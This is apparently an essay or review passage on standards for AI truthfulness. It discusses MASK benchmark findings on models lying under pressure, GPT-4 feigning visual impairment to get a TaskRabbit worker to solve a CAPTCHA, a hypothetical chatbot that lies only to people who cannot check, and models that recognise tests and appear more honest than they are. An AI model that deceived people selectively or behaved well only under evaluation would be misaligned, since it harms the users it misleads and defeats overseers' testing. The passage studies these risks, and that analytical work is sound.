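More capable systems may make fewer honest errors and give fewer inconsistent answers, while more strategic systems may find it easier to mislead with true statements, feign ignorance and lie consistently. If so, standards that ignore an AI's beliefs will wrongly fail honest systems less often and pass deceptive ones more often.

### Selection power

Evans and colleagues define selection power as how strongly a process, such as training, favours statements that serve a purpose. By default, GPT-3 had little of it. It made several false statements in a long conversation, but these did little harm because most people knew not to trust it, and its falsehoods were seldom both believable and important.

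Suppose a sales assistant drafts several replies and sends the one most likely to win the sale. Each draft has a one in ten chance of containing a falsehood, and false drafts always sell better than true ones. If the assistant writes n drafts, the chance that it sends a falsehood is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. That is 10 per cent with one draft, 65 per cent with ten and 99.5 per cent with fifty, although neither the assistant's beliefs nor the quality of its drafts has changed. If true drafts always sold better, the chance would be 0.1ⁿ, so two drafts would cut it to 1 per cent.

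More selection makes a system more or less truthful depending on which is rewarded. Evans and colleagues accept that truth is often rewarded, because true information is useful to people, but they worry about the many situations in which a well-chosen falsehood would do better.

They also worry about personal conversation. Every reader of an article sees the same words, but a chatbot can choose different words for each person. It could tell falsehoods to the people who know least about a subject while telling experts the truth. A regulator who relied on those experts to spot errors would then miss the falsehoods. The effect standard has a similar weakness, because a message that exploits one person's fears might mislead that person without misleading a reasonable listener.

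Developers have seen models choose falsehoods because they are useful. Ren and colleagues describe a case from OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4, in which the model pretended to be visually impaired to try to get a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep programs out of websites). The selection standard handles this case easily, since the claim was false and useful only for getting the worker's help.

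### A speaker that lies only when it is safe

The selection standard should suit strategic speakers. Evans and colleagues suggest a more precise version, in which a falsehood is a lie if, across many similar situations, what the speaker says would vary very closely with what benefits them and very little with the facts.

The assistant that always claims to have two items left fails this test, but a more careful liar might not. Suppose an estate agency's chatbot tells buyers whether a house has ever flooded, and half of the houses have. If a house is dry, the chatbot says so. If it has flooded, the chatbot admits this to buyers who could look up the flood records and tells everyone else that the house is dry. Let q be the share of buyers who can't look up the records. The correlation between what the chatbot says and the facts is then

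r = √((1 − q)/(1 + q))

| Buyers who can't check | Buyers who hear a falsehood | Correlation with the facts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45% | 0.23 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.58 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.99 |

In every row, the chatbot says exactly what benefits the agency. But when only one buyer in ten can't check, its statements also follow the facts closely, because telling the other nine the truth benefits the agency. A judge who considered all the buyers together would have to clear the chatbot, since the definition is met only when statements follow the facts very little.

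When the speaker is strategic, the judge's comparison works only if it keeps the buyer the same and changes only the house. The chatbot tells a buyer who can't check that the house is "dry" whether or not it has flooded, so the statement doesn't depend on the facts. Evans and colleagues require only that the situations be "nearby", which allows comparisons that change the buyer as well as ones that don't.

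That comparison is hard to carry out because the chatbot has to face someone who seems unable to check its claims, and a tester usually can check them. A chatbot that distinguishes buyers who can check from those who can't may also distinguish testers from buyers. A regulator could instead examine the developer's records to see whether training rewarded sales and ignored accuracy. The records would reveal selection that happened in training, but a system that plans its replies could also do some of the selecting during the conversation.

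The judge must also know what benefits the speaker, which is obvious for an estate agency but much less so for a system that has picked up an aim its developer never intended.

### How honesty changed with size

In 2025, Ren and colleagues compared MASK results for 27 models with the amount of computation used to train each one. The rank correlation with training computation, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for the honesty score. Models trained with more computation therefore tended to hold more accurate beliefs but also to lie more under pressure.

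The second figure exaggerates the decline, because small models often have no consistent belief to contradict. Excluding those cases weakened the correlation. It disappeared when Ren and colleagues also ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a model as lying if it lied even once.

The full results allow a closer look at Qwen 2.5, an Alibaba model family that comes in seven sizes. The last column of the table shows lies as a share of the cases in which the model either lied or stated its belief.

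| Size (billions of parameters) | Accurate beliefs | Lied | Stated its belief | Lies as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20.8% | 15.4% | 15.9% | 49% |
| 1.5 | 28.8% | 26.9% | 25.7% | 51% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 33.8% | 30.7% | 52% |
| 7 | 51.6% | 39.0% | 28.9% | 57% |
| 14 | 64.4% | 47.7% | 26.5% | 64% |
| 32 | 63.7% | 43.9% | 28.7% | 60% |
| 72 | 66.0% | 49.2% | 23.2% | 68% |

The largest model lied about three times as often as the smallest. If the share in the last column had stayed at 49 per cent, the largest model would have lied on about 36 per cent of items, so roughly 60 per cent of the increase came from larger models having beliefs and taking positions more often. The rest came from a growing tendency to take the position they didn't believe. The smallest model contradicted itself about as often as random answers to yes-or-no questions would, which looks more like confusion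 than deceit. The pattern is less consistent in Meta's Llama models, where the share rises from 49 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 62 per cent at 70 billion, then falls to 56 per cent at 405 billion.

This supports the first half of the claim, since larger models knew more and gave more consistent answers, but it is weaker evidence that they became more strategic. The pressure to lie in MASK usually comes from instructions or a role. According to Scale Labs' *MASK* page, 15 to 25 per cent of the prompts in most categories, and about half in the disinformation category, directly ask the model to contradict what it believes. A larger model may lie more because it follows instructions better, and a model that writes a false press release because its user asked for one is not serving a purpose of its own.

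Ren and colleagues attribute the differences in honesty largely to how developers design and train their models. In an experiment that supports this, they measured how highly each model valued honest outcomes, such as returning a lost wallet with the cash in it, compared with dishonest ones, such as hiding a product defect to close a deal. Models that valued honesty more lied less on MASK, with a correlation of −0.52 (somewhat stronger without the cases where a model had no belief). Honesty can also change much more than knowledge does. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, accuracy rose only from 80.1 to 82.2 per cent, but the share of cases in which the model stated its belief under pressure rose from 27.7 to 47.6 per cent.

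### Results for later models

Later results are mixed. *Smarter Models Lie Less* compares MASK leaderboard scores with results on three capability tests and finds that more capable models generally lied less.

| Capability test | Correlation with MASK honesty score | 95% confidence interval | Number of data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (difficult academic questions) | 0.15 | −0.21 to 0.50 | 28 |
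| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | 0.52 | 0.23 to 0.70 | 26 |
| LiveBench (a regularly updated mixture of tasks) | 0.47 | 0.15 to 0.71 | 24 |

The correlation with Humanity's Last Exam could easily be zero. All three correlations are higher without Gemini 2.5 Pro, which lied unusually often for such a capable model.

*Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview on a personal blog, reports tests of seven newer models. Accuracy still increased with training computation. Most of the models fell on or below the downward trend in honesty that Ren and colleagues had found, but two were well above it and were also among the most accurate. The preview doesn't name the models or give their scores, and it warns that estimates of training computation are uncertain.

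The leaderboard uses 500 private questions, and its top scores are about 96 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.3 per cent when it reasoned before answering. Evasions still count in a model's favour, and Scale Labs says models evaded the question or had no clear belief in roughly 25 to 35 per cent of cases. If that range holds for the top models, a score of 95 per cent means that they stated their beliefs under pressure in only 60 to 70 per cent of cases.

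The effect of extra reasoning varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 82.1 per cent with extended reasoning and 72.3 per cent without it, while OpenAI's o3-mini scored between 47 and 50 per cent at every level of reasoning effort.

These findings are compatible. Ren and colleagues ranked models by training computation, and most of their models came from 2023 to early 2025. *Smarter Models Lie Less* ranks them by test scores and includes newer ones, which may have had more training in honesty. If two of the most accurate models can be much more honest than others of similar ability, knowing more doesn't by itself make a model lie more or make it honest.

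### Whether mistakes become more consistent

One reason to expect less deception from advanced systems is that their failures may be too erratic to serve any purpose. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by asking models the same questions many times, usually at least 30, and dividing their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, such as always choosing the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

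This measure behaves oddly for a single yes-or-no question. If a model answers correctly with probability p, its average squared error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Its error-incoherence is therefore p. A model that is always wrong scores 0, and one that is right nine times in ten scores 0.9. A model that performs well can have a high score because the measure describes only its remaining errors.

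The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent on questions that needed longer reasoning. Those questions could simply have been harder, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer reasoning than usual were more incoherent than shorter ones, though about as accurate.

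As the Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors on easy general-knowledge questions became more consistent. On the hardest questions, their errors became no more consistent and perhaps less so, though this trend was noisy. More capability should therefore make the museum chatbot's answers more consistent for well-documented paintings, but perhaps not for a portrait that scholars themselves find hard to attribute. Averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but left the bias unchanged, so it would not correct a lie that is the same in every answer.

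Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the technical definition of incoherence has little to do with the word's ordinary meaning. In replies published with that critique, the researchers' side agreed that a name referring to the consistency of errors across samples would be more precise, and that some of the writing overstated the results' implications for superintelligent systems. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle the original paper's conclusion.

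Hägele and colleagues acknowledge the limit of their study that matters most for honesty. Their tasks had correct answers, and they saw no meaningful gap between what developers rewarded and what developers wanted. Where such a gap exists, they worry that bias would come to dominate as models improve, because a capable model would reliably do what its training rewarded. Training that rewards sales and ignores accuracy has this gap. One of the replies to the critique classes a deceptive schemer as a failure of bias, since it would consistently cause an outcome its developers didn't want.

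The measure could also misclassify a strategic liar. If the estate agency's chatbot admits a flood only to buyers who could find out about it anyway, a tester who averages over buyers will see its answers vary. The tester may conclude that the chatbot is merely unreliable, even though it consistently hides floods from buyers who can't find out.

### When a model can recognise a test

Most of this evidence comes from tests, so it is reliable only if models behave the same way when nobody is testing them. *Smarter Models Lie Less* raises the possibility that sufficiently capable models will tell real conversations from fictional scenarios and pretend to be honest. There is some reason to take this seriously, since Smith and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written a MASK prompt.

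Models also change their factual answers according to what they infer about the person asking. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did this in Anthropic's experiments when the prompt hinted that the user meant harm. Hesitating to help such a user is roughly what a developer wants, but the changed answers show that a model's honesty can depend on who seems to be asking, and a model might learn to recognise testers.

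A model that recognises tests could appear more honest than it is. Suppose a model lies in 40 per cent of pressured conversations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90 per cent of test prompts. It will lie on 4 per cent of the test and score 96 per cent, about the same as the models at the top of the leaderboard. There is no evidence that those models do this, but their scores would look the same if they did, and the gap between test scores and behaviour elsewhere could grow as models become better at recognising tests.

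If systems can recognise tests, some standards suffer more than others. The consistency standard is especially vulnerable because a tester collects both the neutral answers and the answers under pressure. Lie detectors have a similar weakness if researchers calibrate them only on lies told in tests. The truthfulness standard is less vulnerable because a judge can apply it to what a system has told customers. Evans and colleagues propose one type of institution to certify systems before release and another to rule on particular statements when somebody challenges them. Recognising tests would help a system with the first but not the second, since it made the challenged statement outside a test.

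Challenges can also fail, because they depend on somebody noticing a falsehood, and a strategic speaker would tell falsehoods mainly to people who won't notice. An inspector who checked a random sample of real conversations would avoid this problem, but only for statements whose truth the inspector can establish, and the checks would sacrifice some privacy.

### Whether a rule against falsehoods could do harm

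Some critics think a narrow truthfulness rule could leave people worse off once AI systems are good at persuasion. If a system still has a reason to mislead people, forbidding falsehoods may lead it to rely more on true statements, stories and careful omissions. The rule would also give people a reason to trust the system, so they would be most trusting of the techniques it now used.

Whether this happens depends on how much deception shifts from false statements to misleading true ones, and on how much trust rises. Suppose that in every 100 conversations, a chatbot states 20 falsehoods and makes 10 misleading but true statements, and people believe half of what it tells them. They end up with 15 false beliefs. After the rule, it states no falsehoods, and people believe 90 per cent of what it tells them.

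| After the rule | Misleading truths | False beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| No deception moves | 10 | 9 |
| Some deception moves | 17 | about 15 |
| Half of the falsehoods become misleading truths | 20 | 18 |

In this example, the rule does harm if the chatbot replaces more than about a third of its falsehoods with misleading truths.

The best available evidence suggests that it is hard to mislead people as effectively with accurate claims alone as with falsehoods. In the experiments on conspiracy theories by Costello and colleagues, telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut its power to promote a theory by almost two-thirds. People would have had to be about two and a half times as receptive to its accurate arguments to end up equally misled. But nobody told the participants that the chatbot was following an accuracy rule, so the experiments didn't measure the extra trust that critics worry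 such a rule would create. GPT-4o also hadn't been trained to persuade people while obeying the rule, and a system trained for that would probably be better at it.

The critics also argue that clumsy lies teach people to be careful, and that a rule removing them leaves only deception that people are unlikely to notice. Too much trust may also last longer than too little, because a company that distrusts a reliable system loses money and has a reason to reconsider, while someone misled by a system may never find out. This is a reasonable worry, but it would be odd to leave customers exposed to false claims about heaters so that they learn to be suspicious. Developers could teach the same lesson by showing people examples of misleading conversations that contain no falsehoods. The critics doubt that companies would advertise the limits of their own guarantees, and they are probably right about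 most companies unless a regulator requires it.

A rule can only penalise statements its judges recognise as false, so it rewards systems for saying what the judges will accept. An impossibility theorem by Friedl and colleagues shows that training can't guarantee a system that reports the truth rather than one that predicts its evaluators' judgments. The difference hardly matters where the judges are reliable, as with flood records, but it matters a great deal where a popular belief is wrong or a government has appointed the judges.

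The critics' argument is weakest for present uses in which most falsehoods are accidents. A chatbot that invents an airline's refund policy is not trying to mislead the passenger, so a rule that reduces its errors won't lead it to deceive in some other way. The argument is much stronger for systems whose training rewards them for changing what people do.

### Whether judging beliefs would work better

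Evans and colleagues chose a rule against falsehoods partly because outsiders can enforce it using only the statement and the facts. They rejected a rule against harmful falsehoods because a judge would have to trace the consequences of each statement, often through several people, and would miss anyone who never discovered the deception. The critics' objections don't remove the advantage of easier enforcement, since a standard that covered every misleading impression would require judges to work out what each listener had concluded.

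A strategic system could also pass a belief-based test by holding convenient false beliefs, as the heater assistant did, or its developers could make its beliefs too hard to read. Lie detectors caught prompted lies more easily in more capable models, but most detectors did badly on models trained to hide a belief. Evans and colleagues suggest certifying particular kinds of system whose honesty is easier to verify, but they expect this to require close oversight and to restrict developers' designs. If the scheme were voluntary, developers with more to hide would have less reason to join.

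If belief-based tests worked, they would still have a major advantage: they could reveal lies about things the evaluator doesn't know. The share of such things grows as systems learn more than the people who check them. Evans and colleagues compare the extreme case to a hunter-gatherer judging whether birds evolved from dinosaurs. They hope people could check such claims with help from other AI systems, but that would depend on those systems being truthful.

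The negligence clause may also become less informative, because comparing a system with its competitors helps little when they all make the same mistake. Hägele and colleagues cite earlier studies suggesting that larger, more capable models make more similar errors.
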